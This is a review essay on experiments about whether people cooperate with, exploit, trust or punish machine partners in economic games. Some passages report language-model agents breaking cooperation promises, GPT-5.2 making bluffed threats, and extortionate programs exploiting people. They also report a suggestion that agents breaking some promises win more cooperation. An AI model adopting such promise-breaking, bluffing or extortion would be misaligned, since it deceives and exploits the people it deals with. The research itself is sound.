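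Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people trusted human and machine partners. For trust shown in behaviour, such as taking a risk on the partner, their Bayesian analysis strongly supported there being no difference. For trust measured by questionnaire, the evidence was ambiguous and results varied widely between studies. Strategic choices in economic games did not differ significantly either, so we shouldn't expect a machine penalty in every game. Lower concern for machines seems to be the more general cause of the penalty, with distrust adding to it in some settings, probably including the ChatGPT experiment.

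### Guilt in Japan and the United States

If people exploit machines because they feel no guilt about it, they should exploit them less in places where people do feel guilty. Karpus and colleagues ran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan in 2021 and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the trust game, Japanese second players shared with an AI 56% of the time, compared with 34% for Americans, and with a human 66% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese players cooperated about equally with both (42% with the AI and 41% with humans), whereas Americans cooperated 13 percentage points less often with the AI than with humans.

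After the game, people who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt from 0 to 6, averaging 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Japanese participants felt much the same about exploiting a machine as about exploiting a person, while Americans felt bad only about exploiting a person. Japanese participants also reported more anger and disappointment, so they may tend to give higher ratings, but that wouldn't explain why it mattered more to Americans whether the partner was a machine.

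This fits the idea that guilt restrains people, but can't prove it. People reported their guilt only after choosing and seeing the result, and those who would have felt worst about exploiting the AI may have cooperated for that reason. A person who has just taken all the points also has a motive to decide that taking them did no harm.

Karpus and colleagues say that people in Japan do not exploit machines, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Japanese second players still shared 10 percentage points less often with an AI than with a human. That gap was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real one. The evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States is better, but it comes mainly from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, among players who expected cooperation, the difference between the countries could easily be due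 to chance.

### Who gets the machine's points

Many experiments don't make clear whether anyone receives the machine's points. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* reports that people who knew nothing about the machine's payoffs formed self-serving beliefs about them and, as a result, showed little concern for the machine. Part of the machine penalty may therefore come from unclear instructions.

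Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game and Chicken with new participants and told half of them that the AI earned money for an institution. People still exploited the AI in the trust game. In Chicken they exploited it less than before, though by then the pandemic was under way and people had become more cautious and cooperative in general.

In the ChatGPT experiment, the human partner received the money whether or not ChatGPT had made the decision. Second players in the trust game returned 8% less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them. In the American experiment, the share who split the points fell by more than half. The human beneficiary probably explains some of this difference, but the experiments also differed in their payoffs and in how participants could respond.

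*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) also used an agent that played on behalf of a human. The agent was not a language model, and the data are from 2022. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human, which differs from the American result. But when the same players met for a known number of rounds, people cooperated less with the agent. Participants who said they expected cooperation were more likely to defect on an agent than on a person. So exploitation can occur in repeated games too, even when the loss falls on another human.

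### When people can talk to the machine

Participants in most of these experiments could not communicate with their partner. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) let people chat with GPT-5.2, a language model that OpenAI released in late 2025. The 234 participants, recruited at two British universities, each played seven prisoner's dilemma games, with an 80% chance after each round that the game would continue. The payoffs were 37 for defecting on a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The model started every game with no memory of the previous one. An earlier version, from March 2026, had fewer participants and drew different conclusions.

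People who couldn't chat with GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49% of rounds. GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated in the first round, but only 50% to 65% of people did, depending on the game. Cooperation broke down in 64% of these games, and in 99.6% of those breakdowns the person defected first, without provocation from the AI.

These defections usually earned the person fewer points than cooperating would have, so a selfish person who understood how the model played would have cooperated. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of the people who couldn't chat always defected, and that the model mostly played tit-for-tat. Games last five rounds on average, so someone who always defects against a tit-for-tat player can expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points, compared with 5 × 30 = 150 for someone who always cooperates.

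The people who always defected seem to have misjudged the AI. Some may have expected it to defect, while others may have expected it to keep cooperating whatever they did, in which case constant defection would have earned them 5 × 37 = 185 points. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask people what they expected, so we can't tell from their data whether people distrusted the AI or were trying to exploit it. Experience corrected some of the error, and mutual cooperation rose from 34% of rounds in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

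The experiment had no group in which people played each other without chat, so the 49% doesn't show that people cooperated less because their partner was a machine. Such a group might have cooperated even less. In an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler with the same payoffs, people who couldn't talk cooperated with each other 26% of the time, though random errors made cooperation riskier there.

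A single chat before the game raised cooperation with GPT-5.2 to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated 76% of the time. The difference in the AI's favour was only marginally significant and shrank to 3 percentage points in the last three games, but there was no sign of a machine penalty, where people cooperate less with a machine than with a person. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) also found, with 1,152 participants, that language-model agents could overcome this penalty in social dilemmas when the players could communicate.

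A chat might help with either kind of misjudgement. The model typically proposed mutual cooperation and explained that it would answer defection with defection, which could reassure people who distrusted it and would warn those who hoped to exploit it. The chat might also make people feel bound by an agreement.

The conditions in this experiment favoured the AI somewhat. Before each round, people had 120 seconds to chat with the AI, because the model was slow to reply, but only 40 seconds to chat with another person. Half of the messages between people were no more than two words long. The researchers also ran the two groups that chatted with the AI in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham. Any difference between the students in the two cities would affect both main comparisons, although recruitment and instructions were the same.

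Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with humans and cooperate unconditionally with the AI. When people could chat before every round, tit-for-tat seemed to be the most common strategy against a human, at 40%, and no one appeared to use it against the AI. Unconditional cooperation seemed to be the most common strategy against the AI, also at 40%, compared with 15% against a human.

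That conclusion depends on very few observations. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation differ only in rounds after a defection, which made up 16% of rounds in the games with the AI and 29% in the games between people. The difference in tit-for-tat was significant, but the difference in unconditional cooperation fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). In the games with a chat before every round, the AI defected first less than 2% of the time, so hardly any of these people had to decide how to respond to an unprovoked defection.

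## How people respond when a machine defects or breaks a promise

GPT-5.2 rarely defected first in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, so the experiment provides little evidence about retaliation. Most of the evidence comes from older models and from programs that researchers designed to exploit people.

### One model under three labels

Jiang and colleagues recruited fifteen men and fifteen women aged 18 to 29, nearly all of whom used language models at least once a week. Each person played three fifty-round games in random order and earned money for their points. The researchers said the opponents were a rule-based program, a language model and a human, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the moves in all three games. In the game against the supposed human, an experimenter in the next room presented the model's choices as their own.

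People cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the supposed human, 47.5% with the supposed rule-based program and 47.7% with the language model. The increase under the human label was statistically significant and came mainly from the men. When people believed they faced a human, they also took 14% longer to choose their moves than with the language model and 21% longer than with the rule-based program.

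The two machine labels led to almost the same average level of cooperation but to different patterns over time. People at first cooperated more with the language model than with the rule-based program, but cooperation with the language model fell sharply after about round 15. Since the averages are nearly equal, people must have cooperated less with the language model than with the program for much of the rest of the game. Jiang and colleagues think the model's defections caused the fall, and that people reacted badly to them because they had expected better from a language model.

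Participants' comments in interviews fit this account. They said they defected early against the rule-based program to find out how it would punish them. One expected to work out its pattern, and another felt nothing when it defected because "it's just the fixed choices of code". They were more careful with the language model. One worried that it would label them as someone who betrays, and another wanted to make a good impression so that it would learn to cooperate. Once it had betrayed them, participants tended to dismiss it as a bad actor, and some were angry. One found it funny but was also a little angry, and wished it were less clever.

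The questionnaire results were consistent with this. Of the 30 participants, 25 (83.3%) condemned the language model's betrayals more than the rule-based program's, 26 (86.7%) said they had punished or rewarded the language model more often, and 19 (63.3%) were more eager to beat its score.

None of this shows that early defections set off retaliation. Jiang and colleagues did not control when the model defected, so nobody can match the fall after round 15 to particular defections. The model was also reacting to the participants. If they defected more under one label, it may have defected more in return, in which case their later choices would reflect both their feelings about the label and their response to being punished. The interviews add another difficulty, because defecting in round two to probe a program is the same move as defecting to punish it.

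Two of the four behavioural measures leave out the opening rounds. Jiang and colleagues start counting at round ten because, they argue, people are still exploring before then. That is reasonable for studying settled habits, but it discards the rounds that matter most for studying how people respond to an early defection.

One of these two measures, "trust restoration tolerance", is also hard to interpret. It is the number of cooperative moves the opponent made between a breakdown and the return of mutual cooperation, divided by the number of rounds that passed. The average was 0.436 for the supposed human and 0.359 for the language model, a significant difference. Jiang and colleagues describe the score as the amount of conciliation a person requires before forgiving, so a high score would mean that people forgave slowly. But they also describe it as the extent to which people accept friendly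 gestures, which would give a high score the opposite meaning. The score also depends on how often the model made such gestures. We therefore can't tell from it whether people were more forgiving towards the supposed human or the language model.

### Broken promises

Jiang and colleagues' participants could not talk to their opponents, so the model could not make promises. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* and its preprint, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, report an experiment in which people and GPT-4 agents exchanged four messages before each round. The 1,152 participants were students at Chinese universities. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10.

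The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. They told the selfish agent to maximise its own payoff and the cooperative agent to maximise both players' payoffs. They told the fair agent to maximise its own payoff while also caring about fairness and about its partner, though somewhat less than about itself. They did not tell any agent to make, keep or break a promise.

All three kinds of agent often reached an agreement with the person to cooperate. The cooperative agents always kept it, the fair agents sometimes broke it and the selfish agents often broke it. People who knew they were facing machines cooperated with the fair agents about as much as other participants cooperated with humans. They cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and even less with the selfish ones. The results were similar when people knew only that their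 partner might be a machine.

Surprisingly, the agents that never broke a promise did worse than those that sometimes did. The preprint explains this by strong reciprocity, a willingness to cooperate but also to stop when the other side doesn't. Game theory researchers who read the agents' written reasoning judged that the fair agents broke promises mainly to avoid a risk or an unequal outcome, whereas the selfish agents did so mostly to gain points. Participants who met fair agents guessed that most other participants would cooperate, while those who met cooperative agents were split between expecting others to return the kindness and expecting them to exploit it.

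The researchers also plotted people's cooperation against how often the agents broke promises. Cooperation rises and then falls, with a peak, calculated from the published coefficients, where agents break about 18% of their promises. The researchers didn't vary promise-breaking on its own, so the curve doesn't show that breaking a few promises would make an agent more successful. The cooperative agents supply the points at zero and the selfish agents supply most of those at the high end, so the curve largely repeats the comparison between personas, which also differed in what they wrote. Causation could also run the other way, since an agent that breaks promises to avoid risk has more reason to do so when its partner seems likely to defect.

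People had a new partner in every round, so the experiment does not test retaliation either. They could, however, learn how agents of that kind tended to behave.

*When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) used six-round games in which the partner was an AI or a human, and either cooperative or not. When the partner proposed cooperation in the first round, 80% to 90% of participants agreed, and more than 75% kept their promise. If the partner kept proposing cooperation and honoring its promises, about 60% to 80% of participants did the same, whether the partner was an AI or a human. Participants were less likely to commit to cooperation or choose it with an uncooperative AI. People evidently take into account whether a machine keeps its word, but the cooperative and uncooperative partners differed throughout the game, so the effect of a first broken promise remains unknown.

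Players can also threaten to punish a defection and then not do it. Anwar and Georgalos report that players carried out only half of these threats, and they conclude that threats are largely bluff. The figure comes from 108 threats made by people and GPT-5.2 in the games with a chat before every round. Only 1.6% of people's 849 contributions to those chats contained a threat, about 14 in all, so GPT-5.2 must have made at least 94 of the 108. The result therefore mostly describes GPT-5.2's bluffing.

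### A machine that always defects

In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024), 1,847 people each played ten indefinitely repeated games online. Some played other people. Some played an imitator, a program that copied choices recorded in the games between people. The rest played an optimizer, a learning algorithm trained to earn as many points as possible against the imitator. Participants knew which kind of opponent they had. Each player earned 90 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 120 and the cooperator earned nothing.

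The optimizer learned to play very differently depending on how long the games were likely to last. When the chance of another round was 0.4 or 0.55, it never cooperated. When the chance was 0.85, it opened every game by cooperating. This matches a threshold from game theory,

δ\* = (*T* − *R* + *P* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*) = (30 + 40)/120 = 7/12 ≈ 0.58.

The grim-trigger threshold for the same payoffs is lower, at 0.375, because its formula leaves out *P* − *S*, the amount a player loses by cooperating alone.

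The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round. It leaves out each person's first three games, which the researchers treated as practice.

| Chance of another round | With a human | With the imitator | With the optimizer | Optimizer's opening move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 41% | 26% | 10% | Defects |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% | Defects |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% | Cooperates |

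The imitator opened with cooperation about as often as people did, so the gap between the human and imitator columns is a machine penalty. In the top two rows, people cooperated even less with the optimizer. Most of this further drop seems to come from experiencing the optimizer's defections. More than half of the participants opened their first game against it by cooperating, but the rate fell steeply in the second game and was close to zero by the tenth. Knowing that the algorithm was designed to seek profit could account for some of the drop.

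People learned to defect from that experience, but they didn't necessarily want to punish. Against an opponent that always defects, a player gets 40 points by defecting and nothing by cooperating, so even someone with no interest in revenge would stop cooperating.

The bottom row shows the results for a more cooperative machine, an optimizer that always opened with cooperation. People opened with cooperation less often against it than against humans. They averaged 87 points a round while the optimizer averaged 56, so the optimizer must often have cooperated while the person defected. It punished defection too little to prevent this.

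### Extortion

A machine can also take advantage of people while cooperating much of the time. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), sixty German biology students each played sixty rounds against a program. The researchers didn't tell them whether their opponent was a computer or a person. Each program was either extortionate or generous, in a strong or mild version, and its probability of cooperating depended only on the previous round. The table gives the probabilities for the two strong versions.

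| Previous round | Extortionate program cooperates | Generous program cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| None (first round) | 0% | 100% |
| Both cooperated | 69% | 100% |
| Only the program cooperated | 0% | 18% |
| Only the person cooperated | 54% | 100% |
| Both defected | 0% | 36% |

William Press and Freeman Dyson had discovered that a player can choose such probabilities so as to force a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the extortionate program in the table makes sure that, over a long game,

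person's average − 1 = (program's average − 1)/3.

If both players always defect, each gets 1 point a round. For every point the person gains above that level, the program gains three. A person who cooperates in every round averages 1.91 points, and the program averages 3.73. Cooperating is still the person's best option, because a person who never cooperates averages about 1 point. The generous program loses three points for every point the person loses, measured from the 3 points each player gets for mutual cooperation.

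A person who refuses to cooperate with the extortionate program gives up some money but costs the program more. Many students did this. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 68% with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one person in thirty facing generosity. Against the strong extortionate program, each ten-percentage-point drop in a person's cooperation cost that person 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. The extortionate programs earned more than their opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

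Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment for unfairness. Another possible explanation is that the students did not realise that cooperating would earn them more points. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complicated and gave similar incentives, but those programs were easier to learn from. They cooperated in the first round, so a student who also cooperated got 3 points immediately and could keep cooperating. The strong extortionate program cooperated only after a student had cooperated in at least one round where the program defected, which gave the student 0 points.

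Overall, people cooperated 81% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. The gap probably overstates how strongly they reciprocated, because the programs cooperated more with people who cooperated more. The rounds that followed a program's cooperation therefore came disproportionately from people who were cooperative anyway.

### Knowing that the extortioner is a computer

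The students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment may have thought they were punishing a person. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students and the two strong programs. They told half of the students that the opponent was a computer and made the games either 60 or 500 rounds long.

Students who didn't know they were playing a computer behaved much as the German students had, and the generous program earned more than the extortionate one. Among students who knew and who played 500 rounds, the extortionate program earned more, with 2.94 points a round compared with 2.26 for the generous one. These students cooperated with the extortionate program 68% of the time and with the generous one 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their cooperation with the extortionate program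 rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred.

Both the length of the game and whether students knew they were playing a computer mattered. In 60-round games, extortion earned no more than generosity even when students knew. In 500-round games where students didn't know, their cooperation with the extortionate program did not rise significantly as the game went on, so too little time to learn doesn't fully explain their resistance.

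Wang and colleagues also found that students were more willing to cooperate after a defection if they knew a computer had made it. The researchers suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. This finding is the best evidence against the idea that a machine's defection provokes as much retaliation as a human's. It also fits how Jiang and colleagues' participants described the rule-based program, as something to figure out rather than get angry with. But those participants did get angry with the language model, and nobody in the 2016 experiment played against one, so people might resist extortion by a chatbot for longer than extortion by a simple program.

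### When people can't single out the machine

In all these experiments, people had one partner at a time and could see what it did. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put a bot in a group with three people. Each player received 100 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a shared account. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so each contributed token brought the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to the person who gave it. One kind of bot always contributed everything, another matched the group's previous average, and a third contributed nothing. The researchers labelled the bot as a human in some groups and as an AI in others.

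The 236 participants played ten rounds and contributed about the same amount whichever bot they played with. Contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and gradually fell to between 30 and 40. The label made no detectable difference either, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 5 tokens. People gave more after rounds in which the others had given more. The statistical model controls for those earlier contributions when comparing the bots, so it could miss an effect that a bot had by changing the group total, but the raw averages barely differed.

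Participants did not visibly punish a machine that contributed nothing. They saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who was holding back. They could punish it only by contributing less themselves, which would also have hurt the two other people.

In the repeated games above, people could punish their partners only by withholding cooperation. They may behave differently when they can reward or punish partners directly. Mutzner and colleagues describe an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025) with groups in which participants believed that all their partners were machines. Allowing punishment increased cooperation but did not remove the machine penalty, whereas allowing both rewards and punishment removed it.

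### Does early defection provoke tit-for-tat?

People cooperate less with machines that defect. The most direct evidence on early defection comes from an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in which people cooperated less in round two if their partner had defected in round one. Both players chose their first moves at the same time, so the participants could not have provoked the defection. Blonski and colleagues' participants also cooperated much less after one game with a machine that always defected.

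It is much less clear that this response is usually tit-for-tat. Anwar and Georgalos estimated that, against GPT-5.2, 9% of people who couldn't chat played tit-for-tat and 40% played grim trigger. Among people who chatted once before the game, the estimates were 8% and 56%. These estimates are uncertain, especially for the people who chatted, because so few of their rounds came after a defection.

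Some people don't respond at all when a machine defects. Depending on the version of the experiment, people retaliated after 32% to 72% of defections, for an average of 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. GPT-5.2 retaliated more. Without a chat, it almost always retaliated, for an average of 2.4 rounds, and it often kept defecting until the game ended.

The motive is also uncertain. Someone who defects after a machine does may want to punish it, avoid another loss or see how it reacts, or may have planned to defect anyway. Hilbe and colleagues have the best evidence of punishment, because their students lost money by not cooperating, but those students didn't know they were playing a machine. In Wang and colleagues' study, when students knew this and had enough time, most of this resistance disappeared.

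These experiments also don't isolate the effect of an early defection on the rest of the game. The extortionate and generous programs made different first moves, but they also followed different rules in every later round. The same is true of the agents with different personas and of the optimizer. So it is fairly well established that a first-round defection makes people less cooperative in the next round, but it hasn't been established that such a defection starts a tit-for-tat exchange.

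### An experiment that would test it

A better test would use two machines that differ only in their first move. One would start by cooperating and the other by defecting, and from round two onwards both would copy the person's previous move. The researchers would assign people to the machines at random. After each round, the game would have a nine in ten chance of continuing, so nobody would know when it would end.

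The researchers could then take the people who cooperated in round one and compare how often they defected in round two, depending on whether the machine had first cooperated or defected. The difference would be the effect of the machine's first move. Selecting these people causes no bias, because they chose to cooperate before seeing what the machine did.

The next few rounds would show what kind of response it was. After an opening defection, these four strategies lead to different moves:

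| Person's strategy | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the defection | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Tit-for-tat | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Grim trigger | Defects | Defects | Defects |

To separate punishment from self-protection, the researchers could tell some of the people who had cooperated that the machine would certainly cooperate in round two, which is true because it copies their first move. Those people would have no need to protect themselves in that round. Some would still defect to get 5 points, but that temptation would be the same whether the machine had opened by cooperating or defecting. If people defected more often after the machine had defected, the extra defections would look like punishment.

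The machine's points should go to a real person, and participants should know it. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (2023), an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis found that people reciprocated with machines much more when a human received the machine's earnings than when nobody did. If nobody receives the points, participants might not retaliate simply because they see no reason to take points from a machine.

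A comparison with human partners would be harder to arrange without deceiving people. Another participant could enter the same moves from a script, but people would wrongly assume that this partner was free to choose.

The experiment would also have to be far larger than the one by Jiang and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in round-two defection from 30% to 45%, the researchers would need about 160 people in each group who cooperated in round one. Only 50% to 65% of people did so with GPT-5.2 when they couldn't chat, so the researchers would have to recruit roughly 250 to 320 people per group. Testing whether people retaliate more against humans than against machines by a similar margin would take about twice as many people in each group.

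The tit-for-tat claim would be stronger if the opening defection made many more people defect in round two and most of them cooperated again in round three. If they kept defecting in rounds three and four, grim trigger would describe their behavior better.

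## Early and late violations compared

A violation on an AI's first move matters more than one on its eleventh if people form a lasting impression at the start, but less if they begin with little trust to lose. Psychologists tested both ideas with partners that people believed were human, and other researchers have since tested them with algorithms. The results for algorithms conflict, partly because experimenters measured trust at different points.

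### Two defections at different times

Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008), in *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a program they believed was another participant. The students first read a short text on the benefits of cooperation. The program defected in rounds 1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12, depending on the group, and otherwise cooperated. For a comparison group, it never defected. Twenty rounds after the defections, the researchers announced that ten rounds remained. The table shows how often students cooperated in those ten rounds, in experiments with 138 and 108 people.

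| Program defects in rounds | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% |
| 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% |
| 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% |
| Never | 88% | 83% |

Defections in rounds 11 and 12 had no visible effect on cooperation by this stage, but defections in rounds 1 and 2 still lowered it after twenty rounds in which the program had done nothing wrong. In the first experiment, the effect of defections in rounds 6 and 7 did not differ significantly from that of an immediate defection, but in the second it did.

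The averages in the top row combine two groups, since most of these students must have cooperated in nearly all of the last ten rounds or in hardly any. If a group cooperates 69% of the time, the standard deviation can be at most about 0.46, which happens when everyone either always or never cooperates. It was 0.41 in the first experiment, and 0.45 out of a possible 0.49 in the second. So the early defections seem to have turned a minority against the partner for good, while most of the others went back to cooperating.

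Some of that minority may have been exploiting the program. It cooperated whatever they did, so anyone who retaliated would have found that defecting earned them more and went unpunished. But first impressions seem to have mattered too. In the second experiment, Lount and colleagues asked students what they thought of their partner right after the defections, before they could have discovered that the program wouldn't retaliate. Those ratings statistically accounted for the effect of timing on later cooperation. Anger was also highest after an immediate defection, but it faded and did not account for the effect.

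The researchers treated cooperation in the last round as the strictest test of trust. Across both experiments, students who had experienced defections at any time cooperated less in that round than students who hadn't. The difference was small and significant only on a one-sided test. Cooperating in the last round earns less than defecting whatever the partner does, so it may measure goodwill as much as trust.

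The text on cooperation probably made the immediate defections more shocking. In *When trust backfires*, which also used prisoner's dilemmas between people, those who began with low trust tolerated early defections better than those who began with high trust. People who expect little from a machine may therefore take an early defection more calmly than these students did. Later defections are not always less harmful. Lount and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bottom and colleagues in which defections around round 15 provoked stronger emotions than those around round 5, though it did not include a defection at the very start.

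### A model in which order leaves no trace

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a simple model of how trust changes with experience. They represent a person's trust by a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The model's prediction of trust is the average of that distribution:

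trust = α/(α + β).

Each success by the machine adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. Suppose that a person starts with α = 2 and β = 1, and that a success adds 1 and a failure adds 3. The table shows ten successes and one failure for this person, in two orders.

| Outcomes so far | Failure, then ten successes | Ten successes, then failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
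| 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The early failure lowers trust by 0.33, and the late one lowers it by only 0.17 because the person already has ten successes to weigh against it. Trust ends at 0.75 in either order, because α and β are running totals and the order of events cannot affect their final values.

An experimenter could still find a difference, depending on the measure. Final trust is the same in both cases, but trust averaged over all eleven outcomes is 0.60 with the early failure and 0.85 with the late one. Recovery, however, is slower after the late failure. Trust takes 36 successes to return to 0.92, compared with six to return to its starting level of 0.67 after the early failure.

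Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated surveillance drones for a hundred trials and rated their trust after each trial. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. For most people, a failure affected trust more than a success did. The model didn't fit some people, including four who reported very low trust almost throughout and others whose trust fluctuated far more than the drones' performance could explain.

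The model can explain only part of what Lount and colleagues found. By the time the last ten rounds began, their students had seen 20 cooperative rounds if the program defected immediately and 30 if it defected in rounds 11 and 12. With the numbers above, that would put trust at 0.76 and 0.82, respectively. The actual gap in cooperation was about 24 percentage points. Trust may not translate directly into cooperation, but a gap that large suggests that something besides the running totals affected cooperation.

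### How an early failure could last

Perhaps people stop using the machine and so never see it succeed. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, had each participant decide sixty times whether to let a robot deliver medicine on its own or to steer it themselves. The robot succeeded on its own 75% of the time. The researchers fitted a model in which a person's trust is either high or low. In the model, low trust became high with probability 0.21 after the robot succeeded on its own, but never after a delivery that the person steered.

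People with low trust let the robot work alone only about half the time. Ignoring the small chance of regaining trust after a failure, their chance of returning to high trust was about 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.21 = 0.08 per delivery, half what it would have been if they had always let the robot try. They would need about 13 deliveries on average instead of 6. These estimates come from only 16 people, and the reasoning is slightly circular because the model infers low trust partly from the decision to steer. But the mechanism is plausible for any machine that people can avoid.

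Retaliation can also prolong the damage. If it starts alternating defections, as in the fifty-round example, an earlier start means more rounds are affected. Each new defection by the machine would also count as another failure in the Beta model.

People may also give later successes less weight once they have formed a bad opinion. The Beta model rules this out because it counts every success equally. It also rules out any effect of failures coming close together. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), language models deciding how much to check a teammate's work kept their checking high for longer after clustered failures than after the same number of scattered ones. People may or may not react the same way.

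### Algorithm aversion

Much of the research on errors by machine advisers goes back to *Algorithm aversion*, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. As *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* recounts, they ran five studies in which people predicted real outcomes, such as how well MBA students would do or how many airline passengers would depart from each US state. Participants first saw forecasts by an algorithm, a human, both or neither, then chose whose forecasts to rely on. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were much less likely to choose it, even when it had done better than the human.

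All the mistakes came before the choice, so these studies did not test the effect of timing. They did suggest that people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. Other researchers soon found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's.

More recent experiments with generative AI have found fairly mild reactions to errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

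Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen should have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on their group. Participants in every group bid less than that, but the shortfall was smallest in the group where the tool had failed most. Between the groups with the fewest and most failures, bids fell by 6 cents, while the success rates would have justified a fall of 20. Participants did not abandon the tool after a few mistakes. They had to write their own prompts, so the low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill.

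People may also fail to notice errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the helpful model 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In another experiment with feedback, people relied on language models more than on human advisers (83% against 65%).

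These results considerably narrow the claim about algorithm aversion. People can turn away from a machine after it errs, but only if they recognise the error, so an unnoticed error doesn't damage trust more by coming early. Many people also now start out trusting a chatbot more than a person.

### Early errors by machine advisers

*When Algorithms Err* (2023) provides the clearest evidence that early errors do more lasting damage. In two experiments, Kim, Yang and Zhang compared a substantial error made when people had just begun using a predictive algorithm with one made after long use. The early error caused a large, persistent drop in reliance, while the late error caused a smaller, temporary one. When people had more control over how to use the predictions, the timing of the error no longer made a significant difference.

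The persistence contradicts the Beta model, at least if people kept seeing the algorithm succeed. Control might have its effect because it lets people keep using an algorithm they doubt, giving it only as much influence as they like, so that they continue to collect evidence that it works.

*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) found less lasting harm. Its 208 participants evaluated 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from an algorithm. Trust fell after both early and late errors and recovered quickly from both. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it recovered too. This roughly fits the Beta model, in which early errors cause a deeper fall but no permanent difference.

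Two older experiments show that results depend heavily on who is judging and how researchers combine the ratings. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020), participants reviewed 40 images of insects and similar animals that a simulated classifier had labelled, 19 correctly and 21 incorrectly. Some saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. About half the participants had studied entomology, and the rest knew little about it.

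The order made no significant difference to the novices' trust, presumably because they couldn't tell which labels were wrong. They overestimated the classifier's accuracy in both orders. The experienced participants reported much higher trust on average when the correct labels came first. Those who saw the correct labels first lost trust as the errors appeared, while those who saw the errors first began with low trust that rose only slightly. One participant who saw the errors first noticed that the classifier had improved towards the end, but by then distrusted its outputs.

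That average would have differed even if the early errors had no lasting effect. Participants rated their trust after every five images, so those who saw the correct labels first gave about half their ratings before seeing any errors. The questionnaire at the end is a fairer test, and the effect of order on its results just missed significance (p = 0.055). The experienced participants' estimates of the classifier's accuracy did depend on the order, which is better evidence of a lasting first impression. But 21 errors in a row are very different from a single violation, so the result may not apply to a system that is usually right.

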